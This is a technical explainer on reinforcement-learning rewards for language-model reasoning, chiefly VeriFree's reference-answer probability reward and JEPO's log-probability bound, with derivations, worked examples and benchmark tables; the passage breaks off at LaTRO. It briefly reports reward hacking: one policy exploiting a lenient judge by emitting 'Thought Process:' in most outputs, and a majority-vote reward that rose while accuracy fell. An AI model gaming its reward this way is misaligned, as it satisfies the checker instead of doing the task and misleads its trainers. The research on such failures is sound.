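# Rewarding free-form reasoning by the likelihood of, or similarity to, a reference answer

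## What problem do these rewards solve, and how are they computed?

Likelihood rewards and similarity rewards are two ways to train a language model to reason, using reinforcement learning, on questions that have a reference answer but no reliable way to check a new one. The model writes several attempts at each question, a reward function scores each attempt, and a parameter update makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. A likelihood reward is high when the model's reasoning leads it to assign a high probability to the reference answer. A similarity reward is high when the model's answer resembles the reference answer. Most work on both dates from 2025 and 2026 and grew out of a simpler method that had already succeeded in mathematics and programming.

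That simpler method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Each training example has a question x and a reference answer y⋆. The model being trained, called the policy because it assigns probabilities to possible outputs, writes out its reasoning, known as the trace z, and then a final answer y. A verifier compares y with y⋆ and returns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, trace the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way without first showing it worked solutions. The trace earns credit only through the answer that follows it, so the method depends on the verifier recognising a correct answer.

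### Where the checking fails

In mathematics, the verifier is usually a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. Such programs fail easily outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemistry question that asks for the partial pressures of ethanol and 1-propanol in a mixture. The reference answer is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The model answered in a full sentence, giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol. This is correct and arguably clearer than the reference, but the rule-based program marked it false. The same program also rejected an answer of 4.9 N·m because the reference was 4.9 J, although the two units are equal.

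An engineer could add a rule for units and another for sentences, but there would always be more rules to add. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible to write such rules for free-form answers in ordinary language. Measured error rates support this view. Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, had judged correct, and the rule-based program accepted only 22.2% of them. Lists and free text were among the worst cases. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report less extreme figures in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule programs recognise 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35 to 58% in general science. At least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are correct.

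The obvious fix is to have a second language model read the question, the reference and the new answer, and judge whether the two answers agree. Ma and colleagues built such a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, and it agreed with Gemini on 78.7% of the same 50,000 answers. That comparison makes the verifier look somewhat better than it is, because it was trained on Gemini's verdicts and because a sample of answers that Gemini had approved cannot show how often the verifier accepts wrong ones. Using the verifier in training gave a modest gain. After 120 steps, a four-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, compared with 58.1% with the rule program.

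Building the verifier model also took a lot of data. Ma and colleagues started with about 5 million web-crawled instructions and used one Gemini model to pick out roughly a million questions with short, checkable answers. Another Gemini model wrote eight candidate solutions per question, and they discarded questions where all eight failed or all eight succeeded. About 230,000 questions remained. During training, the verifier has to stay in memory alongside the policy and process a query for each attempt. The hybrid arrangement in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reduces the load by sending the verifier only the answers that the rules have rejected. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that one hybrid increased training time by 25.7% for a gain of 2.3 points.

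A language-model verifier's errors are probably its more serious drawback, because many of them are false positives (wrong answers accepted) rather than false negatives (correct answers rejected). Gupta and Joshi cite results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a rule program had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Training amplifies whatever earns reward, so a policy that can reliably trigger a false positive tends to do so more often. In one run they describe, the judge tended to approve stock phrases that open a piece of reasoning, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

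### How rewards turn into an update

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the policy (the model being trained) assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To train the policy, current methods sample several outputs for the same question, called a rollout group, and compare each output's reward with the others' to get its advantage. Training then makes an output's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

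Two formulas for the advantage are in common use. Write rᵢ for the reward of output i in a group of G outputs, m for the group's mean reward, s for its standard deviation, and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) sets

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

while REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average of the other outputs only:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

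*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to remove the critic, an extra network that earlier methods trained to predict the expected reward. Using a verifier model adds an extra network again. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often samples far more outputs per question than its predecessors, because it computes each output's advantage entirely relative to the other outputs for the same question. Yu and colleagues sample eight outputs per question. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied RLOO, an older estimator, to language models. RLOO leaves an output's own reward out of the average, which keeps the estimate of the expected reward unbiased.

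Suppose the policy writes four outputs for the ethanol question. The table shows their advantages under a string-matching program and under a verifier that makes no mistakes.

| Output | Matching: reward | GRPO | RLOO | Correct verdict: reward | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" | 1 | +1.73 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.67 |
| 2. The right values in a sentence | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.67 |
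| 3. "26.3 torr, 30.0 torr" (liquids mixed up) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| 4. "70.0 torr, 11.3 torr" (shares mixed up) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.67 |

Because the string-matching program gives output 2 a reward of 0, training pushes the policy away from this correct answer just as strongly as from the two wrong ones. If output 1 had also been written as a sentence, all four rewards would have been 0, so all four advantages would have been 0 and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

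GRPO and RLOO always rank the outputs of a group in the same order, but they scale the advantages differently, which starts to matter once rewards can take values other than 0 and 1. If every reward in a group shrinks by a factor of a thousand, the RLOO advantages shrink by the same factor, while the GRPO advantages hardly change because the standard deviation shrinks too.

### Scoring the reference, or scoring the answer

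Both substitutes for a verifier keep this machinery and change only where rᵢ comes from. A likelihood reward takes four steps:

1. The policy writes a reasoning trace. If it goes on to write an answer, the training program discards that answer.
2. The program puts the reference answer in the place where the policy's answer would have stood.
3. The policy processes the question, the trace and the reference in one forward pass, a single run through the network. It has nothing to generate, since every token is already there, and the pass yields the probability of each reference token given everything before it.
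4. A formula combines these probabilities into one reward for the trace.

The methods differ mostly in the fourth step. If a reference has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product, 0.36, is the probability of the whole reference. This is the probability reward, which Zhou and colleagues derive from the 0/1 reward. The logarithm of that product, −1.02, is the log-probability reward, which *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses. The average of the three probabilities, 0.73, is the mean-probability reward, the basis of Yu and colleagues' method. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares all three rewards under the same conditions.

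For the ethanol question, a trace that works out 0.300 × 100.0 and 0.700 × 37.6 nearly settles the answer, so the reference becomes probable, while a trace that swaps the two shares makes it improbable. Suppose the reference has probabilities of 0.60, 0.50, 0.08 and 0.02 after the four traces (invented figures). The RLOO advantages are then +0.40, +0.27, −0.29 and −0.37. Output 2 now has a positive advantage, because its full sentence is not used in the calculation. The reward is also unaffected by a mistake that the policy makes only in the final answer, after a sound trace. Zhou and colleagues' update partly compensates for this with a reference-answer term, which trains the policy directly to write the reference after the trace.

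The splice in the second step has to account for tokenization. The bracket that closes an answer tag can merge with the text after it into a single token, so the same tag may be split into different tokens before the policy's answer and before the reference. Zhou and colleagues end the trace just before that bracket, which puts the boundary in the same place during sampling and scoring.

Likelihood rewards remove the need to keep a verifier model in memory. Zhou and colleagues also drop the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so they don't need to keep a copy of that model either. Preparing the data is harder to avoid. Yu and colleagues trained on 77,000 questions from a collection by Ma and colleagues, which Gemini models had already filtered for short answers that a verifier could check. Success on these questions is weaker evidence that the method works on messy ones than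 the phrase "without verifiers" might suggest.

A similarity reward scores the answer the policy wrote, which a likelihood reward discards. The program sets the policy's trace aside, and a metric compares the answer with the reference. The metric may count shared words and phrases, as the machine-translation score BLEU does. It may also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, or be a neural network that learned to score text from human ratings. None of these metrics requires the policy's token probabilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such rewards in translation and other fields, including software repair, where SWE-RL scores a code change by its similarity to a stored one.

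The simplest metric is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. On the ethanol question, it gives output 2 three quarters of the marks, which is better than zero, because the output contains "30.0" and "torr" twice but has "26.32" instead of "26.3". Output 3 mixes up the liquids but gets full marks because it contains all four words. Metrics that account for word order would give it a lower score, but they would still measure resemblance rather than correctness. A likelihood reward has a different weakness because it relies on the policy's own probabilities, which change during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) falls between the two families. It keeps the policy's answer, and its reward is the expected probability of the reference given that answer.

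Some similar-sounding rewards use no reference answer. They reward the policy for confidence in its own output, for example when it concentrates its probability on few tokens, or for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. Yu and colleagues somewhat confusingly call their signal the model's "intrinsic probability", but they mean the probability of the reference answer, which came from outside the model. The reference matters because a confidently wrong policy scores the maximum under a confidence reward but close to zero under a likelihood reward, provided that the reference is right. Kwiatkowski and colleagues, reviewing the reference-free work, find that these rewards mostly sharpen what the starting model could already do and tend to lead to reward hacking or a loss of diversity. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to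 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

| Reward | What the policy writes | What the score measures | What training needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule program | Trace and answer | Whether the answer matches the reference, 0 or 1 | Reference answers and hand-written rules |
| Verifier model | Trace and answer | A second model's verdict on the answer | Reference answers, the second model and data to train it |
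| Likelihood reward | Trace; an answer is optional | Probability of the reference's tokens after the trace | Reference answers |
| Similarity reward | Trace and answer | Resemblance of the answer to the reference | Reference answers and a text metric |
| Confidence reward | Trace and answer | The policy's certainty, or agreement among its samples | Questions only |

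## Why can the probability of the reference answer replace a correctness check?

The policy samples its final answer, so a verifier can give the same reasoning trace a 1 on one attempt and a 0 on the next. The trace itself is better judged by how often the answers that follow it are correct. If only one string counts as correct, that frequency is exactly the probability the policy assigns to that string after the trace, so there is no need to sample or check an answer. Zhou and colleagues built their method, VeriFree, on this fact.

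### From a verdict to a probability

Write π(z | x) for the probability that the policy writes trace z in response to question x, and π(y | x, z) for the probability that it then writes answer y. Training with a verifier maximises the expected reward J:

J = E_z E_y [ 1{y is correct} ]

Here E_z is an average over traces, E_y is an average over the answers that may follow a given trace, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Now suppose that the reference y⋆ is the only correct answer, so that "y is correct" means that y matches y⋆ character for character. The inner average is a sum over every answer the policy could write, with each answer's probability as its weight:

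J = E_z [ Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1{y = y⋆} ]

Every term of this sum is zero except the one for y⋆, which leaves

J = E_z [ π(y⋆ | x, z) ]

The quantity in the last pair of brackets is the probability reward. The derivation is exact, so a policy that maximises one objective also maximises the other. For example, if the policy would write the reference three times in ten after a given trace, the correctness check averages 0.3 on that trace, and a single forward pass over the trace and the reference gives the same 0.3.

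The probabilities in the formula must be the ones the policy samples from. During training, Zhou and colleagues therefore sample at temperature 1 and don't cut off unlikely tokens, so that sampling doesn't distort the policy's distribution.

### What the update teaches

Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient, ∇J. Written as a sum over traces, J is Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y⋆ | x, z). Both factors depend on the parameters, so the product rule of calculus gives two terms. The identity ∇π = π · ∇log π then turns each term back into an average that the training program can estimate from sampled traces. With R(z) short for π(y⋆ | x, z), the result is

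∇J = E_z [ R(z) · ∇log π(z | x) + R(z) · ∇log π(y⋆ | x, z) ]

The first part, the reasoning term, makes a trace more probable in proportion to its reward, and so teaches the policy which traces to write. The second part, the reference-answer term, teaches the policy what to write after the trace. It is ordinary supervised training on the reference, except that its strength depends on how well the trace already supports that reference. Yang and colleagues point out that this decomposition explains how the reward can shape a trace that no verifier evaluates.

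In practice, Zhou and colleagues replace R(z) with the RLOO advantage in the reasoning term but keep R(z) in the reference-answer term. The terms need different treatment because subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only for text that the policy sampled, where the pushes towards some outputs and away from others cancel on average. The policy sampled the trace, but the reference answer came from the dataset, so subtracting a baseline in its term would change the expected update.

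In the ethanol example, the third trace, which mixes up the two liquids, has a weight of −0.29 in the reasoning term and 0.08 in the reference-answer term. Training makes the trace less probable, but it also slightly raises the probability of the correct pressures after it. At full weight, the reference-answer term would train the policy to give a correct answer after faulty reasoning, which is one of Zhou and colleagues' objections to log-probability training.

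### Removing the noise from sampled answers

The two objectives are equal on average, but the methods differ in training, which uses only a handful of samples. For the trace after which the reference has a probability of 0.3, a single sampled answer scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Averaging the scores of more answers sampled after the same trace gets closer to 0.3, but slowly.

| How the trace gets its score | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of a score of 0 |
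|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 0.3 | 0.46 | 70% |
| Average of 4 sampled answers | 0.3 | 0.23 | 24% |
| Average of 8 sampled answers | 0.3 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Probability of the reference | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

The noise matters because training compares traces with each other. Suppose a second trace gives the reference a probability of only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the first. If each trace is scored by checking one sampled answer, the two tie 66% of the time, and training then favors neither. The better trace wins 27% of the time and the worse one 7%. If the exact probabilities are used as scores, the better trace is always ahead by 0.2.

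Zhou and colleagues prove the general version. Their theorem states that the variance of VeriFree's gradient estimate is never larger than that of the verifier-based estimate, provided that the verifier accepts only the exact reference. The technique is known as Rao-Blackwellization. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it for policy gradients, one takes an unbiased estimate that depends on two random quantities and replaces it with its average over one of them while holding the other fixed. VeriFree holds the trace fixed and averages over the answer. The proof needs only one more step, the law of total variance, which splits the verifier-based estimate's variance in two:

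Var(verifier estimate) = E_z [ Var_y(verifier estimate, given z) ] + Var_z(VeriFree estimate)

The first part is the noise from sampling answers. A variance can't be negative, so neither can this part, and the inequality follows. If the policy writes the two traces above equally often, the variance of the one-answer reward is 0.16. Exact scoring removes the 0.15 that comes from the answers and leaves the 0.01 that comes from the traces.

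The theorem guarantees that VeriFree's estimate is no noisier than one that samples the answer, but the improvement may be small. Its size depends on how uncertain the answer still is after the trace. Many traces end by stating the result. If the reference answer then has a probability of 0.99, the variance from sampling an answer is only about 0.01, so there is little noise to remove.

There is some evidence that noise from sampled answers can hold training back. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) describes GRPO-MA, which samples several answers after each trace and averages their rewards to estimate what VeriFree computes exactly. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason in continuous vectors rather than words. With a budget of eight answers per question, training with two trains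 of thought and four answers each reached 84.46% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while four trains of thought with two answers each reached 82.49%. With two trains of thought, going from four answers to eight added only 0.06 points. A written trace may determine the answer more fully than reasoning in vectors does, so the benefit could be smaller for ordinary traces.

The RLOO baseline reduces the second part of the variance, which comes from the random sampling of traces and which exact scoring does not reduce. When Zhou and colleagues trained their smallest model without the baseline, its final accuracy on MMLU-Pro was more than 3 points lower.

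The baseline also preserves the equality with exact-match training, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation breaks it. The standard deviation depends on the sampled rewards, so averaging the divided rewards no longer gives the same result as dividing the average. Zhou and colleagues describe VeriFree as compatible with GRPO's normalisation. VeriFree will run with it, but then no longer optimises the objective from which they derived the reward.

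### When several strings are correct

The derivation requires exactly one correct string, but most questions have more than one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference is "8/5", but "1.6" is also correct, and so is `\frac{8}{5}`, the same fraction written in the typesetting language LaTeX. The reward includes only the probability of "8/5".

The table gives invented probabilities for two traces. The first calculates in decimals and gets the right result. The second uses fractions, after which the policy splits its probability between 8/5 and other answers.

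| Trace | "8/5" | "1.6" | `\frac{8}{5}` | Wrong answers | Probability of a correct answer | VeriFree's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decimals, sound | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 2. Fractions, shaky | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

VeriFree gives the second trace a higher reward, although a perfect verifier would reward the first much more. This happens because 0.65 of the first trace's probability is on correct answers that receive no reward. The reference-answer term adds to this effect by moving probability to "8/5", some of which must come from "1.6".

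*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for the general case. When several answers are correct, the expected 0/1 reward after a trace is their total probability. VeriFree's reward is only the probability of the reference answer, so it can understate the expected reward but never overstate it. Summing over all the correct answers would fix this, but for answers in ordinary language, listing them all is about as hard as writing a verifier.

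The error is harmless if it affects all traces for a question equally. If the reference's wording receives a third of the probability of a correct answer after every trace, all the rewards shrink to a third and their order stays the same. Under RLOO, the question then has less influence on training. The order can change only if some traces favour the reference's wording more than others do, as in the table. This may be why a single reference often works better than expected under the strict assumption. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that a pretrained model already has a general grasp of correctness and learns more than the reference's exact wording, much as supervised fine-tuning on answers in one style produces a model that can follow instructions broadly.

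Zhou and colleagues also tested how much it matters that the reference leaves out equivalent correct answers. They had an eight-billion-parameter model, which they had trained with a rule-based verifier, answer the questions in MATH-12k, a mathematics training set. A checking program picked out the correct answers, which gave each question a set of equivalent references. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this extended data did slightly better on four mathematics benchmarks than one trained on the original references. Zhou and colleagues call the limitation minor, but mathematics is a mild test of it, because a number is usually written in only a few ways, while a sentence can be phrased in many. For example, one of their training questions is which kind of object the period-luminosity relation is used for. Their trained model answered "Cepheid variables", and the reference was "cepheid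 variable stars".

Gupta and Joshi conclude that VeriFree exchanges the false positives of model verifiers for the false negatives of exact matching. This is right on average, because VeriFree's reward and the exact-match reward have the same expected value. In mathematics, it may even understate VeriFree's false negatives, since rule programs allow for some differences in notation and VeriFree's reward does not. In an audit they cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. However, VeriFree's false negatives are less severe. An exact-match program gives the decimal trace 0 whenever the policy writes "1.6", while VeriFree gives it 0.30 every time.

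### Joining the trace to the reference

The equality also holds only if the reference answer is placed exactly where the policy would have written its own, so Zhou and colleagues end the trace just before the closing bracket of the answer tag. If the tag's tokens differed between sampling and scoring, the update would apply to a sequence that the policy never produced, which can destabilize training that relies on samples from the current policy.

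A new, dedicated token between trace and answer would also fix the boundary. Zhou and colleagues decided against one because the starting model would not have seen it in pretraining, and an unfamiliar token could harm performance. They instead cut the text just before the tag's closing bracket. Standard vocabularies contain no token that joins the last letter of the tag's name to the bracket, so a token boundary always falls there. Sampling can also stop at the shortened tag, so that the policy never generates an answer that the program would discard.

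When Zhou and colleagues instead split the text at the complete tag, training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model became unstable, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro stayed below that of the standard version.

### Training data and results

Zhou and colleagues started with the question collection by Ma and colleagues and kept only questions whose reference answer has fewer than seven tokens. They then used a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to remove noisy questions. This left about 61,000 questions on many subjects. The length limit suits a reward that multiplies token probabilities. Six tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a reward of 0.26, while sixty such tokens would give less than 0.000002.

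Zhou and colleagues applied VeriFree directly to base models from Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Base models have only been pretrained, and these received no supervised fine-tuning before VeriFree. Training took about 4,000 updates for the two smaller models and 3,000 for the largest, with 16 questions per update and eight traces per question, on a single machine with eight H100 processors.

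For comparison, they trained a second version of each model with the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier by Ma and colleagues. These versions used Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Their reward also gave −0.5 to an answer in the wrong format and subtracted up to 0.5 if an answer's length differed from the reference's. Because of these differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the verifier.

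| Test | Parameters | Base model | Verifier-trained twin | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 1.7B | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| SuperGPQA | 4B | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 8B | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1.7B | 17.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4B | 24.7 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
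| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 38.9 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. On MMLU-Pro and on SuperGPQA, which has about 26,000 graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, VeriFree roughly equals its twin at the smallest size and is slightly ahead at the larger ones. There is only one figure per trained model, so it is hard to say whether leads of about a point would recur in a second training run. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, VeriFree scores lower than its twin at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though the six-point gap at the smallest size amounts to only twelve questions.

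GPQA-Diamond scores are also unstable. Zhou and colleagues retested the 4B and 8B models under six sampling settings. The 4B VeriFree model beat its twin in five of them, and the 8B model beat its twin in three. One of the six settings is described the same way as the setting in the main results (always choose the most probable token, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens), yet the 8B model scored 48.5% there and 44.4% in the main results. I would not put much weight on either side's lead on this test.

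Part of the gain over the base models probably has little to do with reasoning. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would earn 25%, but the smallest base model scored only 17.7%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Zhou and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they repeated the experiment with OctoThinker, a three-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3. The base model scored 5.2% on MMLU-Pro, which they attribute to poor instruction-following. VeriFree raised this to 36.2% and the verifier to 35.5%.

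The claim that VeriFree can match Qwen's own post-trained models needs a qualification, because the comparison limited answers to about 8,000 tokens. Under that limit, the 8B VeriFree model scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro and Qwen's version with extended thinking scored 66.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, raising the limit to 32,000 tokens increased the Qwen model's score from 36.4% to 58.6%, while the VeriFree model stayed below 49% at both limits.

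MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and GPQA-Diamond are multiple-choice tests. Zhou and colleagues chose them because they are easy to grade, but they also hide the method's main weakness. The only correct answer to each question is the letter of the right option, so the models never have to phrase an answer whose wording could differ from the reference.

The mathematics benchmarks do require written answers, which a program checks for equivalence to the reference. Results are uneven. The 8B VeriFree model beat its twin on MATH-500 by 80.8% to 76.2%, and on the AIME 2024 competition problems by 25.2% to 17.8%. On Minerva Math, a set of quantitative science problems, it scored 30.5%, below both its twin's 39.0% and the base model's 38.2%. The smallest VeriFree model trailed its twin on four of the six mathematics tests. Zhou and colleagues also trained an 8B model on data with every mathematics question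 removed, and it still improved on the mathematics tests.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing the derivation, Zhou and colleagues trained the 4B model on MATH-12k twice, once with VeriFree and once with a rule-based verifier, which is fairly reliable in mathematics. The VeriFree model scored 84.6% on MATH-500 and the verifier-trained model 83.8%. On five other mathematics tests, their scores were equal or nearly equal, except on AIME 2024, where the VeriFree model scored 21.5% and the verifier-trained model 18.5%. In their separate comparison, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also found similar accuracy for all the rewards based on reference answers when the model always chose its most probable token.

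At 8 billion parameters, VeriFree reached a given accuracy on MMLU-Pro in fewer updates than the verifier-based recipe. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to VeriFree's lower gradient variance, which is plausible, but extra reward terms and verifier mistakes could also have slowed the verifier-based recipe. They also report that the average probability of the reference answer and accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose together over training, with a correlation of 0.82. Two quantities that both improve during training will usually correlate, so this correlation doesn't establish that the better of two traces for the same question gets the higher reward.

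Zhou and colleagues also trained the 4B model without the seven-token limit, using the data from Ma and colleagues, which includes longer references. The model scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, 34.5% on SuperGPQA and 45.5% on GPQA-Diamond, close to the results with the shorter references. But Ma and colleagues had selected questions with short, checkable answers, so even the longer references are much shorter than an essay or a proof.

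## What changes when the reward is the logarithm of that probability?

The probability reward for a long reference is too small to learn from, but its logarithm stays in a usable range. For sixty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the logarithm is −13.4. Yang and colleagues therefore consider log-probability rewards generally more practical for long references. The logarithm also changes which questions and traces influence training most, and how hard training pushes the policy to write the reference after a bad trace.

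### The trace as a hidden variable

The training data contains questions and reference answers, but not the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Statisticians call a quantity that affects the data without appearing in it a latent, or hidden, variable. Tang, Wang and Munos (2025), in *Learning to chain-of-thought with Jensen's evidence lower bound*, treat the trace as such a variable. Their method, JEPO, aims to raise the total probability of the reference over all the traces that the policy might write, each weighted by how often the policy writes it. With natural logarithms, the quantity to maximise is

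log π(y⋆ | x) = log E_z [ π(y⋆ | x, z) ]

The average inside the logarithm is VeriFree's objective J, so the two methods have the same ideal policy for a single question. Over a whole dataset they can differ, because the gradient of log J is ∇J / J, and dividing by J gives more weight to questions on which the policy rarely produces the reference.

The division also causes a practical problem. A training program can estimate both ∇J and J from sampled traces, but the ratio of the two estimates is biased. JEPO gets around this with Jensen's inequality. Because the curve of the logarithm bends downwards, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

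log E_z [ π(y⋆ | x, z) ] ≥ E_z [ log π(y⋆ | x, z) ]

The right-hand side is the expected log-probability reward, and sampled traces give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. Increasing it raises a lower bound on the quantity that JEPO is meant to maximize.

The bound can be loose. Suppose the policy writes two traces equally often, and the reference has a probability of 0.5 after the first and 0.001 after the second. The policy then produces the reference about a quarter of the time, with an average probability of 0.2505, whose logarithm is −1.38. The bound is the average of the two logarithms, −0.69 and −6.91, which is −3.80. It is 2.42 too low because the reference is so unlikely after the second trace.

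This gap is exactly a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the distribution of traces the policy writes with the distribution of traces that precede the reference when it appears. In the example, the policy writes each trace half the time, but when the reference appears, the first trace has preceded it 99.8% of the time. The gap falls to zero when every trace the policy writes gives the reference the same probability, for instance because the policy has stopped writing the second trace.

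The standard way to tighten the bound is to train a second model that is given the reference and generates traces likely to lead to it. That model might have to be as large as the policy, so Tang and colleagues use the policy itself to generate the traces.

### Which improvements count most

The logarithm changes what an improvement is worth.

| Change in the reference's probability | Gain in probability reward | Gain in log-probability reward |
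|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Under the log-probability reward, the gain in reward depends only on the factor by which the probability increases, so a tenfold increase adds 2.30 wherever it starts. This helps on questions the policy can barely answer, where the probability reward gives almost no signal. But the policy gains little from becoming surer of an answer it already gets right half the time.

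The reward also has no lower limit. It is much lower for a probability of 0.0001 than for 0.01, so the policy does better if it leaves some probability on every plausible answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that this smooths out the policy's predictions. That would fit their finding that log-probability training did worse than training with the other rewards in mathematics when the policy sampled its answers.

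### The update

As with VeriFree, the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

∇E_z [ log π(y⋆ | x, z) ] = E_z [ log π(y⋆ | x, z) · ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y⋆ | x, z) ]

The first is the reasoning term, now with the log-probability as the reward. JEPO subtracts a leave-one-out average from this reward, as RLOO does. The second is the reference-answer term, which now has a weight of 1 for every trace, however poor. VeriFree weights this term by R(z) because it rewrites the gradient of a probability in terms of its logarithm, but JEPO's reward is already a logarithm. Without any trace, only this term would remain, and JEPO would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

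### Averaging before taking the logarithm

Tang and colleagues also derive a tighter, multi-sample bound. It averages the reference's probability over n sampled traces and takes the logarithm afterwards:

L_n = E [ log( (1/n) Σᵢ π(y⋆ | x, zᵢ) ) ]

With n = 1 this is the bound above. It can only get tighter as n grows, and it approaches the true value in the limit. For the two traces with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, it improves quickly:

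| Traces per group | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | −3.80 | −2.59 | −1.76 | −1.47 | −1.38 |

The reward is now computed for the group as a whole, so a trace's advantage has to measure that trace's contribution. JEPO calculates this advantage as the logarithm of the group's average probability minus the logarithm of the average without that trace.

The reference-answer term also changes, because differentiating log( (1/n) Σᵢ π(y⋆ | x, zᵢ) ) weights each trace by its share of the group's total probability. The next table applies the three rewards to the four ethanol traces, for which the reference answer's probabilities were 0.60, 0.50, 0.08 and 0.02.

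| Trace | Advantage: probability | Advantage: log-probability | Advantage: multi-sample | Share of reference-answer term: log-probability | Share of reference-answer term: probability or multi-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.60) | +0.40 | +1.87 | +0.41 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 (0.50) | +0.27 | +1.62 | +0.25 | 25% | 42% |
| 3 (0.08) | −0.29 | −0.82 | −0.22 | 25% | 7% |
| 4 (0.02) | −0.37 | −2.67 | −0.27 | 25% | 2% |

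With the plain log-probability reward, the fourth trace's advantage is more than three times as negative as the third's, because 0.02 is only a quarter of 0.08. The two advantages are nearly equal with the probability reward, and the multi-sample version is close to that here. On a harder question, with all four probabilities a thousand times smaller, the probability advantages would shrink by the same factor, but the multi-sample advantages would not change. The multi-sample bound therefore compares the traces for one question much as VeriFree does, without giving less weight to hard questions.

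VeriFree and JEPO also divide the reference-answer term among the traces in the same proportions, but the term's total weight differs. JEPO's weights always add up to 1, while VeriFree's shrink when the reference is improbable after every trace in the group.

Tang and colleagues make several adjustments to keep training stable. Because log-probabilities vary widely, they divide the advantages by their standard deviation and clip them to between −1 and +1. In the ethanol group, this would bring the fourth trace's −2.67 up to −1. They give outputs in the wrong format a reward of −10 and leave them out of the JEPO loss. They also weight the reference-answer term by a coefficient, whose value matters a great deal. They advise against dividing the log-probability by the reference's length, because JEPO did not work well on proofs when they did.

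### LaTRO, the forerunner

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, had already used the log-probability of the reference to reward traces. They first checked on three models that a correct answer to a school mathematics problem is much more probable after a reasoning trace than without one. Their method, LaTRO, then maximises

E_z [ log π(y⋆ | x, z) ] − KL( π(z | x) ‖ π₀(z | x) )

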